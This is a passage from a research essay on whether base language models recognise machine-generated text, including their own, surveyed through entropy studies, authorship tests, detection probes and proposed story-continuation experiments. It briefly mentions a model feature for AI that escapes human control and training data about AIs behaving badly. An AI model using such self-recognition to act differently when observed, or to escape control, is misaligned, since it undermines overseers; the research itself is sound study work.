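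*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compares 67 base models with their further-trained versions on 48 questions about inner life. Further training raised scores for qualities such as warmth and absorption in 62 of the 67 pairs, so developers evidently change how models describe themselves. But the base models had to reply with a number on a scale. Šekrst points out that this yields complete data but hides what the models would have said in their own words.

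### From answering to using

A question about language models indicates which facts are relevant, but nothing in Mara's story does. If a base model can't answer any such questions, and the questions are good enough to bring out what it has learned, it is unlikely to write a keeper who describes a language model accurately. A model that answers them all has learned the facts needed for Mara's speech, but its score doesn't show whether those facts influence what it writes in a story about the supply boat.

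In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues came closer to showing that models use information without being asked about it. They trained LLaMA-7B with rewards for positive film reviews and gave a much larger reward for any reply in German, which the English prompt never requested. Models that had read the descriptions of Pangolin soon found the larger reward, and after 500 training steps they replied in German 88% of the time. Models trained without those descriptions never found it. The descriptions had therefore influenced behaviour even though nobody had asked what language Pangolin speaks.

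However, the prompt contained Pangolin's name, and the rewards reinforced German once it appeared. Mara's opening has no such name, and nobody rewards the predictor for making her say she is generated. To find out whether a base model uses information about a text's origin without being asked, a tester has to leave out the question and check whether that origin affects the model's predictions.

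## Experiments on whether base models recognize generated text

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a test that comes close to measuring whether base models recognize generated text. They gave language models finished texts, some written by the model itself and some by other models, and measured how uncertain each model was about every next token, without asking it who wrote the text.

### Uncertainty about the next token

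Their measure is output entropy:

H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the model gives two tokens 50% each, and 0.06 nats if it gives them 99% and 1%. Entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its probability, not on which token comes next.

The assistant model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, the latter being about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens. Those two kinds of text differ in style and layout as well as authorship, so the main experiment compared answers to the same questions in the same layouts. Five assistant models answered 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then read every answer as the assistant's turn in a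 chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers in all three layouts, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

To test whether Llama's answers were simply easier for any model to predict, the researchers had each of the five models read all five models' answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap in entropy between a model's own answers and the others' grew with model size, from essentially zero in models of about two billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion.

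On the same set of answers, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same entropy regardless of who had written them. However, the answers labelled as Llama's came from the instruct version, so none of the texts was the base model's own. The result shows that the base model does not treat the instruct version's text as special, but it does not test whether the base model recognises its own.

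OLMo-3 32B allows a better comparison because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training, and each checkpoint read text it had generated itself. The base checkpoint was essentially as uncertain about its own text as about other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, the model was less uncertain about its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. In the other two layouts, it was more uncertain about its own text than about the others'. Training on preferences between replies extended the effect to all three layouts, and reinforcement learning then widened the gap.

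Asvin G. and Lindsey find it surprising that the first two stages produce the effect, because neither trains a model on replies it is generating at the time. One explanation they offer is a cascade in which fine-tuning makes the model more confident in assistant replies, its replies then contain fewer surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens makes it more confident still. If so, at least part of the effect could arise without the model separately judging who wrote the text.

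### What a flat result leaves open

Every text in these comparisons was machine-generated. A base model that could perfectly distinguish machine text from human text, but not one machine's text from another's, might still produce this flat result. Testing whether a model can distinguish machine text from human text would require including human writing.

The OLMo comparison is also between a base model's answers and those of assistants. A base model asked how vaccines work may wander off the subject, which would make its text harder to predict than a focused explanation. This could hide a small drop in entropy caused by recognition. Text from a second base model would make a fairer comparison.

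Recognizing its own text might not change a base model's entropy. At temperature 1, the model's probabilities are already the correct forecast of what it will generate, so recognition would not help it predict the next word and need not make it more certain.

Entropy also would not easily reveal the kind of change that matters for Mara. Suppose that at one point in her story, the probability of a token that begins a remark about being machine-written rises from 0.01% to 1%. This hundredfold increase changes the entropy at that point by only a few hundredths of a nat. Averaged over a 300-token passage, the change is about 0.0002 nats, far below the gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 nats found for the large assistants.

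The texts were answers to simple factual and philosophical questions, not stories, so none contained a character who could comment on the text. The base-model evidence comes from only two models, and Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that the models they compared are well behind the current frontier.

### Predictable text makes predictions more confident

In another experiment, a base model's own output did change its later predictions. Llama-3.1-70B base continued 20 pieces of web text at each of several temperatures. As it wrote, the entropy of its predictions fell at low temperatures, stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, and rose at a high temperature.

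To see why, the researchers kept a passage fixed, added a single token to it, and measured how the entropy changed. They varied how surprising the added token was, where its surprise S is −ln of the probability the model had given it. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

On average, a token that a model samples at temperature 1 has a surprise equal to the entropy H, so the fraction on the right measures how far a token's surprise departs from its expected value. For the base model, β was close to zero. Its entropy changed little after a token that was about as surprising as expected, rose after an unusually surprising one and fell after an unusually predictable one. The instruct version behaved the same way on web text. But in a chat its β was strongly negative, so its entropy dropped even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

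Suppose the base model is writing about Mara with an entropy of 2 nats and samples the word "phone", to which it had given a probability of 1 in 10,000. The surprise is 9.2 nats, and the fraction in the equation is 3.6. If the relationship extends to tokens this rare, the model becomes much less certain about what follows, as we would expect if it could no longer identify the kind of document it is in. But it would respond the same way if a person had typed the word, because the equation includes the token's probability but not its source.

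The falling entropy at low temperature has a similar explanation. A long run of predictable words is evidence that more will follow, whether the source is a machine sampling at low temperature, as in the earlier argument about sampling, or a person filling in an insurance form. The entropy curve looks the same in both cases. The flat curve at temperature 1 is consistent with the martingale result but doesn't confirm it, because entropy is not an estimate of authorship.

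Assistants seem to have another way of noticing words they didn't write, which base models mostly lack. When researchers asked for a food of the model's choice, the instruct model tended to name the same one in every run, while the base model's choices varied widely. The researchers then started the reply with words such as "Haggis is". The instruct model's entropy was higher when they had let it choose the food than when they had asked for haggis, apparently because the inserted words conflicted with a choice it had already made. The base model showed the reverse pattern. A model that hasn't chosen a food, like the chatbot that hadn't chosen an object in twenty questions, has no plan that the inserted words could contradict.

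### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had models summarise news and encyclopedia articles and continue passages from documents. They later showed each model one text at a time, along with the original article or passage, and asked whether the model had written the text. A model scored a point whenever it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human version.

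The chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 57.2%, 61.0% and 65.8% on three sets of texts, and 52.3% on a fourth, which is not clearly better than guessing. The base version scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on all four. Unlike the entropy experiments, this test compares a base model's own writing with human writing.

The test relies on a question, however, and a base model may fail to answer a question even if it has the relevant information. A side result suggests that the base model was at least responding to the texts. Ackerman and Panickssery found that it did worse on pairs of summaries that differed in length than on pairs of equal length. Its own summaries tended to be longer, but it treated length as a sign that somebody else was the author. The chat model correctly treated length as a sign of its own writing. The researchers think it had learned what its own replies look like during further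 training, which the base model had not had.

They also found a pattern of activity inside both networks that responded more strongly to the chat model's writing than to human writing. It was strongest in layers 4 to 6 as the networks read the text, and it appeared in the base model even when the prompt contained no question. The chat model was more likely to claim a text as its own when this activity was stronger, and removing the pattern reduced its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. In the base model, the activity did not predict the answers, and removing it had no effect.

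The base model therefore contains some information that separates assistant prose from human prose but does not use it to answer the question. The researchers derived the pattern from the chat model's texts, so it is not a marker of the base model's own writing.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a follow-up to the entropy experiments, tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would say it had written a given text when speaking as different personas, from librarian to dragon. The base model supplied some of the texts and served as a statistical reference, but did not judge any of them. Speaking as the ordinary assistant, the instruct model put the probability that it had written its own one-sentence summaries at about 0.85 to 0.88, and the probability that it had written the human ones near zero. It gave the base model's summaries an equally high probability, so its criterion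 for its own writing was evidently broad enough to include much that it had not written.

G. also found that the model correctly identified famous passages, such as Shakespeare, as not its own, although it read them with very low entropy. Low entropy alone is therefore not enough to make even an assistant claim a text as its own, and can be only one signal among several. The introduction's claim that base models cannot recognise when they are generating text goes beyond the evidence in the companion paper. That paper found no entropy gap when one base model read its own text, but it did not compare that text with human writing.

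Newer assistants did worse. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but no base models. When asked which of the ten had written a passage, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. They attributed nearly everything to the GPT and Claude families, and in one explanation GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not released it yet. When asked only whether they had written a passage themselves, the assistants averaged 82.1% accuracy on passages of about 100 words and 72.3% on passages of about 500. Always answering no would have scored 90%.

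Much of the disagreement may come from whose text a model has to tell apart from its own. Once the lengths matched, the chat model in Ackerman and Panickssery's study could still tell its own text from human text, but it also had trouble telling it from other assistants' text. Instructions may matter too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes earlier tests with similarly mixed results, including one by Davidson and others in which models seemed to pick the answer they thought best, regardless of who had written it.

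Only three of these comparisons had a base model as the reader:

| Base model | Text treated as its own | Compared with | Asked about authorship? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Answers by its instruct version | Answers by other assistants | No | Almost no difference in entropy |
| OLMo-3 32B | Its own answers | Answers by other models | No | Essentially no difference in entropy |
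| Llama 3 8B | Its own summaries and continuations | Human writing | Yes | Chance |

For Mara, we would want a fourth row for an experiment in which a base model reads its own stories and stories written by humans without being asked anything.

### Signs of machine text inside the network

Research on detecting AI-written text offers partial evidence on whether base models recognize generated text. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) used GPT2-Large, a base model from 2019, to score machine-written text and human replies that first appeared in 2023. GPT-2's probabilities for successive tokens varied more smoothly in the machine-written text. GPT-2 cannot have seen the human replies in training, so memorization does not explain the difference.

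Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, instead trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3-8B (a name that covers both a base model and an instruct version) as it processed human and machine texts. The two kinds of text became separable as early as layer 6, close to the layers where Ackerman and Panickssery found their pattern. Fewer than 100 example texts were enough for nearly the best performance. The classifier's score also rose with the amount of AI editing in a text, so it measured degrees of machine-likeness.

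In both studies, a separate program detects the signal. The classifier was trained on texts labeled by whether a machine wrote them, but a base model gets no such label when it writes about Mara. A signal that a separate program can detect may not influence the network's predictions. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, for example, the pattern had no influence on the model's answers.

The signal may also be missing from the base model's own prose. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B continue sentences written by humans. Two commercial detectors gave the base model's text a 97% and a 99% probability of being human, compared with 30% and 17% for the instruct version's. If base models pick up on the same features as these detectors, they have learned what assistants sound like. A base model could use that information fully and still take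 Mara's story for human work, because the story doesn't sound like an assistant wrote it.

### Naming human authors

Base models can be much better at working out which human wrote a text. People who experiment with them call this ability "truesight", meaning that the model infers a surprising amount about whoever or whatever produced its prompt. Most of the evidence is anecdotal, but janus published figures for two comments on a forum post about testing language models, one by the pseudonymous essayist gwern and the other by the researcher Beth Barnes.

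janus gave GPT-4 base the text of a comment followed by "- comment by", and looked at the probabilities for the next token. After gwern's comment, the model gave 84.6% to the token that begins "gwern". Adding the capitalised form brings the total to about 92%. After Barnes's comment, it gave "Beth" 5.9%, which made her its fourth choice. janus then repeated the test with davinci-002, a weaker base model whose training data ended at the same time.

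The last two rows of this table are calculated from janus's figures. The gain after the other person's comment is how much the probability of the same name rose from one model to the other when the wrong person had written the comment. The bottom row is the gain after the right person's comment minus that gain, in nats.

| | "gwern" | "Beth" |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002, after that person's comment | 1.3% | 0.01% |
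| GPT-4 base, after that person's comment | 84.6% | 5.9% |
| Gain | 4.19 nats (66 times) | 6.36 nats (576 times) |
| Gain after the other person's comment | 2.05 nats (8 times) | 0.74 nats (2 times) |
| Gain that depends on the comment | 2.14 nats (8 times) | 5.62 nats (275 times) |

A gain of 4.19 nats means that GPT-4 base gave the right name about 66 times (e^4.19) the probability that davinci-002 did. About half of the gain for gwern has little to do with his comment, because GPT-4 base was more likely than davinci-002 to name him after any comment on that post. For Barnes, nearly all the gain depends on her comment.

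The weaker model, davinci-002, also showed some ability to match names to comments. It gave each name about four times the probability after the right comment as after the wrong one, although neither name was near the top of its list. Someone who only sampled names from the model would almost never have seen "Beth" and would have concluded that it could not recognize her style.

Two comments are far too few to estimate how often GPT-4 base can identify an author. They are also atypical, because gwern had written more than 11,000 comments on the same forum, and both people had written publicly about language models, so the subject alone rules out most of the population. In a broader but still informal test, someone asked GPT-3 who had written new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. Its estimated accuracy was about 10%, after a rough adjustment for tweets that gave the author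 away, which is impressive given the number of possible authors.

The anecdotes usually leave out the failures. One user asked GPT-4 base for several continuations of a personal blog post. One continuation listed unusual beliefs that the user held, along with some that the user did not, and the continuations missed the user's main interest at the time, AI. Assistants can also identify writers. *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography with entries up to 2026, lists several recent reports of Claude Opus 4.7 doing so.

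### How far the findings conflict

janus suggests that this ability could extend to the model itself: while generating a text, it might infer the text's source as it infers a human author's identity. That would fit janus's reports of stories that start describing their own generation. If base models can recognise gwern from a few paragraphs, it seems odd that they should fail to recognise themselves.

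However, the two tasks differ in what training provides. The training data contained thousands of gwern's comments with his name attached, and learning to connect his style with his name helped the model predict bylines. The data contained no text by the finished GPT-4 base, labelled or not. To recognise its own style, the model would have to notice that a passage follows its own probabilities and infer that it wrote the passage. The base version of Llama 3 8B failed at something like the second step when it noticed the difference in length but drew the wrong conclusion.

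This explanation fits assistants, which become better at recognising an assistant's replies after further training shows them what such replies look like. G. found signs that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct recognises famous authors and its own text partly in the same layers and at the same points in the prompt. An assistant's own style may be one more author's style that it has learned.

So a model can fail to recognise its own text and still be very good at recognising gwern's. The findings conflict more over machine authorship in general, because the training data contains labelled output from earlier models, and a good judge of authors should be able to learn from it what GPT-2 sounds like. GPT-4 base seems to have learned something of the kind, since gwern reports that it eventually accused him of smelling like GPT-2 in a conversation about one of his unpublished essays. It was wrong about gwern,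 but about half of the conversation in its context was machine-written, and we can't tell from the anecdote whether that half prompted the remark.

The negative results are compatible with this, because they come from smaller or less studied models and from tests that could easily miss the ability. The entropy comparisons include no human text, and the only comparison that does include it relied on a direct question to an eight-billion-parameter model. Source inference can also improve greatly from one model to another, as it did between davinci-002 and GPT-4 base. Neither Ackerman and Panickssery nor Asvin G. and Lindsey tested GPT-4 base, so its apparent ability to name people and the failures of Llama and OLMo come from separate experiments.

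janus's method would bring them together. A researcher could take a human story and a base model's continuation of the same opening, put "Author:" after each, and compare the probabilities of names such as "GPT-3". The byline mentions no machine and asks the model nothing about itself. It is also the kind of line base models have learned to complete, so a failure would be harder to blame on the format. Running the test with the base model's own text, another base model's text and an assistant's text would show whether any increase came from recognising itself, from recognising machines in general, or only from recognising the style of chatbots.

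## Whether stories in the training data explain the spontaneous cases

In Miguel de Unamuno's novel *Mist* (1914), Augusto Pérez visits Unamuno to ask about killing himself. Unamuno tells him that he can't, because he is a fictional character and doesn't exist. Augusto replies that Unamuno may be the fictional one, just a pretext for getting Augusto's story into the world. In Luigi Pirandello's play *Six Characters in Search of an Author* (1921), six people interrupt a rehearsal to complain that their author invented them and then refused to finish their story.

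Computers entered these plots later. In Fassbinder's television film *World on a Wire* (1973), an engineer who runs a simulated world learns that his own is also simulated, and *The Matrix* (1999) brought a similar idea to a mass audience. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that become able choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. Since then, ordinary people have written a great deal online about whether they are simulated.

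A base model trained on all this has learned how a character comes to doubt her world, what she says about it and how her friends respond. It can reproduce the pattern in Mara's story without estimating who wrote the story. This explains why characters talk about simulated worlds when only a text predictor is running, and why one character usually objects that his body is real, as Greenstalk did. In *Situational awareness example*, Chakrabarti finds it unsurprising that so many conversations with characters turn to simulation.

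Even passages that seem too strange to be borrowed may have sources. In one forum discussion, someone quoted a text that the assistant Claude Opus 4 wrote when asked for another entry on janus's page of prophecies. It warns the reader three times not to open the file and claims that its words know they are being read. Participants pointed to other texts in the training data that do this, such as the SCP Foundation wiki, a collection of horror stories written as the files of a secret organisation, and Ishmael Reed's poem "Beware: Do Not Read This Poem".

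One participant agreed that such passages use stock phrases but doubted that this settles what they refer to, since a model can only describe something new with imagery it has already learned. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) offers some support for this in its study of an assistant, Claude 3 Sonnet. When someone asked the model how it felt, the active features (internal patterns that each respond to a particular concept) included one for ghosts and souls, one for AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, and one for employees in service jobs. Its developers had trained it to speak about itself, but it still drew on ghost stories to do so. The paper adds that an active feature for self-awareness does not imply that the model is self-aware.

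If we trace every phrase of Mara's speech to *The Matrix*, we still don't know whether the predictor had inferred anything. But we can't use the speech as evidence that it had, because the stories would have been enough to produce it.

### Comparing with what people write

If the spontaneous cases occur only because base models reproduce patterns from human stories, the models' characters should discover that they are simulated about as often as characters do when people continue the same openings.

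Using the same openings matters for this comparison. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared text that base models generated from an empty prompt with their continuations of 1,000-token passages from 1,210 documents. The text from the empty prompt was more similar to the training data. The researchers conclude that it mirrors the data more directly, whereas a prompt narrows the range of topics. The rate in the whole training corpus is therefore a reasonable comparison for a story generated from an empty prompt, but for Mara's story we need the rate in human stories that begin in a similar way.

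A researcher could collect human stories whose openings don't mention AI, simulation or being written, and have a base model continue each opening to the length of the original. The researcher would sample at temperature 1 and keep every continuation. Readers who don't know which endings are human would then count the characters who say they are dreamed, written or generated.

If this happens in 0.5% of the human endings and 5% of the model's, about 200 stories of each kind would probably reveal the difference. If the model's rate is only 1%, the researcher would need about 4,700 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

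*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) already provides some suitable material. Researchers gave base models the openings of texts from traditional English and Czech corpora and let them continue. The models include davinci-002 and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and each corpus has a version generated at temperature 1. The rest of each original text can serve as the human continuation.

The original Brown corpus, on which this family is modeled, has 500 samples, of which 126 are fiction. If AI Brown keeps those proportions and 5% of the stories are relevant, there would be about six relevant stories per model, and a search would almost certainly find at least one. If only 0.5% are relevant, the chance of finding none would be about even. The collection could therefore reveal a strong tendency but would probably miss a weak one.

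A model may also have seen the original texts in training, in which case it could match the human rate just by reciting their endings. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a study of period style, avoided this problem by keeping the books it used for prompts out of the training data for GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. In its published example, GPT-1914 continues a passage on photography by writing that the principle "has been already explained (p. 4)", as a printed manual might, although the model was continuing a single passage and had no access to a page 4.

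No published study appears to have made the comparison for simulation awareness. Šekrst collected about 90,000 continuations, but her prompts were designed to draw out talk about the self, and her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Still, one of her results shows that a model can learn a pattern from stories about AI and use it only when the prompt calls for it. When asked to write its own diary, the instruction-tuned OLMo model described an ordinary human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries. A full account of the spontaneous cases likewise has to explain why Mara's story prompts metafiction when most stories don't.

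### What a difference would mean

If a model's characters did say they were simulated more often than characters written by people do, copying at the human rate could not be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that training corpora differ. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models minimal prompts with no topic. GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Llama wrote literary text more often than any other family, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models often produced religious content. These families can't all be matching a single general rate in human writing, so a researcher should test several of them and, where the training data is public, compare each with its own data.

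Mistakes could also explain the spontaneous cases, because a model's stories contain more oddities like the phone in 1890 than human stories do. To check this, the researcher could insert the same phones into human stories and have the model continue those as well. If the characters say they are in a simulation equally often in both sets, the phones are probably responsible, and there is no need to assume that the model is responding to anything else about the text's origin.

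The content of the characters' remarks could be more informative than their frequency. In *Mist*, Augusto Pérez learns that he has an author, but nothing in the novel could teach him that his words are sampled from a probability distribution, or that his last sentence might have ended differently on another run. Until recently, fiction writers had little reason to include such details. However, modern training data contains many explanations of sampling that a predictor could use when generating a character's words.

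Details that vary between runs would be harder to copy from stories in the training data. No document there can record the temperature at which somebody will later generate Mara's story. Suppose she tends to call her own words suspiciously tidy when the temperature is 0.5 and wild when it is 1.3. Her remarks would then contain information about this text's origin. The predictor would presumably get that information from the prose, which is the source inference we are looking for. High temperature makes every unusual remark more frequent, so the researcher should generate stories at both settings, then measure the probabilities of the two remarks after each story at a single fixed temperature.

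### Models trained on text from before computers

We can't remove Unamuno and *The Matrix* from a finished model, but several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. They did this mainly for historical research and forecasting, where a model trained on text that reveals the outcome is useless.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text dating back to 1700, with a cutoff of 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and reviews model families with a series of cutoffs. Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for every year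 from 1999 to 2024.

These dates determine which ideas a character could have picked up from the training text, assuming that it contained the relevant works:

| Model | Training text | Ideas available to its characters |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | Dreams, books, puppets, automata |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | The same, with Unamuno and Pirandello in translation, and robots |
| ChronoGPT, early cutoffs | Up to about 2000 | Computer simulations |
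| ChronoGPT, latest cutoffs | Up to 2024 | GPT and chatbots |

A Mara written by TypewriterLM could not call herself the output of a language model, because nobody had written about language models by 1913. She could say that she was in a book or a dream. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), for example, Tweedledee tells Alice that she is only a thing in the Red King's dream. Being in a book and being in a dream are the two weakest claims on the scale we used for characters, and neither distinguishes a machine author from a human one.

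Old fiction did contain talking machines. Language Log's *The first conversing automaton* mentions the Talking Turk in E. T. A. Hoffmann's "Automata" (1814) and Karel Čapek's robots, from 1920. Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) even describes a writing machine, an engine at the Academy of Lagado that shuffles words at random while students pick out any that could form part of a sentence. A historical character who said that such an engine was composing her would come surprisingly close to describing a language model and someone who chooses its best branches, but she would have got the idea from Swift.

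Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a base model with the same architecture and training computation as Talkie, but on recent web text. Its release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, describes it as suitable for controlled comparisons. Suppose both models continue the same openings, and a character says that she is simulated or generated in 1% of the twin's stories and that she is dreamed or written in 1% of Talkie's. This would suggest that modern fiction supplies the words for such claims but doesn't create the tendency to make them. The tendency could come from older metafiction, mistakes in the text or source inference. To judge whether it comes from older metafiction, we would need human continuations from before 1931.

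If only 0.1% of Talkie's stories contained such a character, that would show that modern text matters, but we still couldn't tell whether the twin was copying *The Matrix* or inferring that a machine wrote its text. Talkie, as a historical model, would rarely make that inference because it has barely any concept of a machine that could write such text.

Versions of ChronoGPT from the middle years could help, because a 2015 version would have been trained on text about computers and simulated worlds but not about GPT. If simulation awareness were as common in its stories as in the 2024 version's, discussion of modern language models would not be needed to explain it. A sharp rise in the latest versions would mean that stories about simulated worlds are not the whole explanation, although the newer text also contains fiction about chatbots.

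### Problems with the historical comparison

Talkie and its twin differ in the quality of their training text as well as in the ideas it contains. Software transcribed Talkie's text from scanned pages, often badly. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional transcription software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Because Talkie was trained on many garbled pages, it may treat a garbled sentence in Mara's story as a bad scan, while its twin, trained on fewer, might treat it as something to be explained within the story.

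The style of the opening also matters. *Chronologic* (2026) found that the base version of Talkie gave better probabilities for historical answers than every other model it scored this way. Some modern models did worse than chance on longer answers because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than authentic phrasing. A Victorian opening will therefore suit Talkie better, and a modern one the twin, so a fair comparison needs both.

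Modern text also leaks into historical training data. Talkie's outputs show some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running publication that passed their filter because it was dated to the year it began. They also report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". If a lighthouse keeper character in 1870 said this, she would appear to know something about machines and text, but the phrase would have come from a library scan.

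None of the published tests described here measures what characters in the models' stories say about their own nature. Levine and colleagues tested language understanding, numeracy, knowledge and simple programming, and measured how improbable later events were according to the model. Luo and colleagues tested event knowledge, science questions, common sense and instruction following.

A few people have questioned Talkie informally. *ArisC's Shortform* reports that it answered as a man who claimed to remember his childhood. In *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, it answered as an unmarried writer, born in Virginia in 1856, who had studied law but never practised, though the wording of the question invites a human biography. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes asking 100 instances what year it was. The median answer was around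 1860, about seventy years before the training data ends.

These prompted cases suggest that the predictor answers as some plausible human author from its corpus would. They tell us little about whether the network also registers signs of machine authorship, because Talkie can't readily express that in an answer. The chat version is also a poor subject because Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI shapes its behaviour anachronistically. The base version would be a better subject, especially if it only continued stories.

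### Models trained with less discussion of AI

The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained is roughly the opposite control. Its training data should include plenty of modern stories about dreams and authors, but little about AI. The researchers chose what to remove using two lists of terms, one for general discussion of AI and another for intelligent non-human entities that a text portrays negatively, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The lists flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage. The researchers replaced what they removed by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

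The researchers told the models they were AIs in both the two-option questions and a personality questionnaire, so the answers don't show whether a character in an ordinary story would start to suspect that she was generated.

One could give Mara's opening to the filtered and unfiltered models and count how often simulation awareness appears in the continuations. If it were equally common in both, it would not depend on most of the removed AI discussion, and older metafiction would become a more plausible source. A lower rate in the filtered model would be harder to interpret. It could result from losing stories about machines or from losing much of the factual discussion that might help a model recognise machine-written text, since the filter removed both.

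Removing only fiction in which characters discover that they are written or simulated would be more useful, but it is hard to do with a list of terms. Searching for "HAL 9000" is easy, but Unamuno's conversation with Augusto contains few words that distinguish it from any other argument between two men.

Adding stories would be easier than removing them. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents about AIs that behaved well or badly, some written as science fiction or film plots, and added them at about 1% of the training data. They report that adding documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit of the well-behaved examples. A full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so a late addition to an existing model would take much less computation.

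A researcher could use the same method to add stories in which characters learn that a human novelist is writing them, with no mention of computers, and train a second copy of the model on equally strange stories about another theme. If the first model's characters then said more often that a language model was generating them, their claims would be drawing on the plot of human metafiction, with a language model in place of the novelist. If they only said more often that a novelist was writing them, the claims about language models would need another source.
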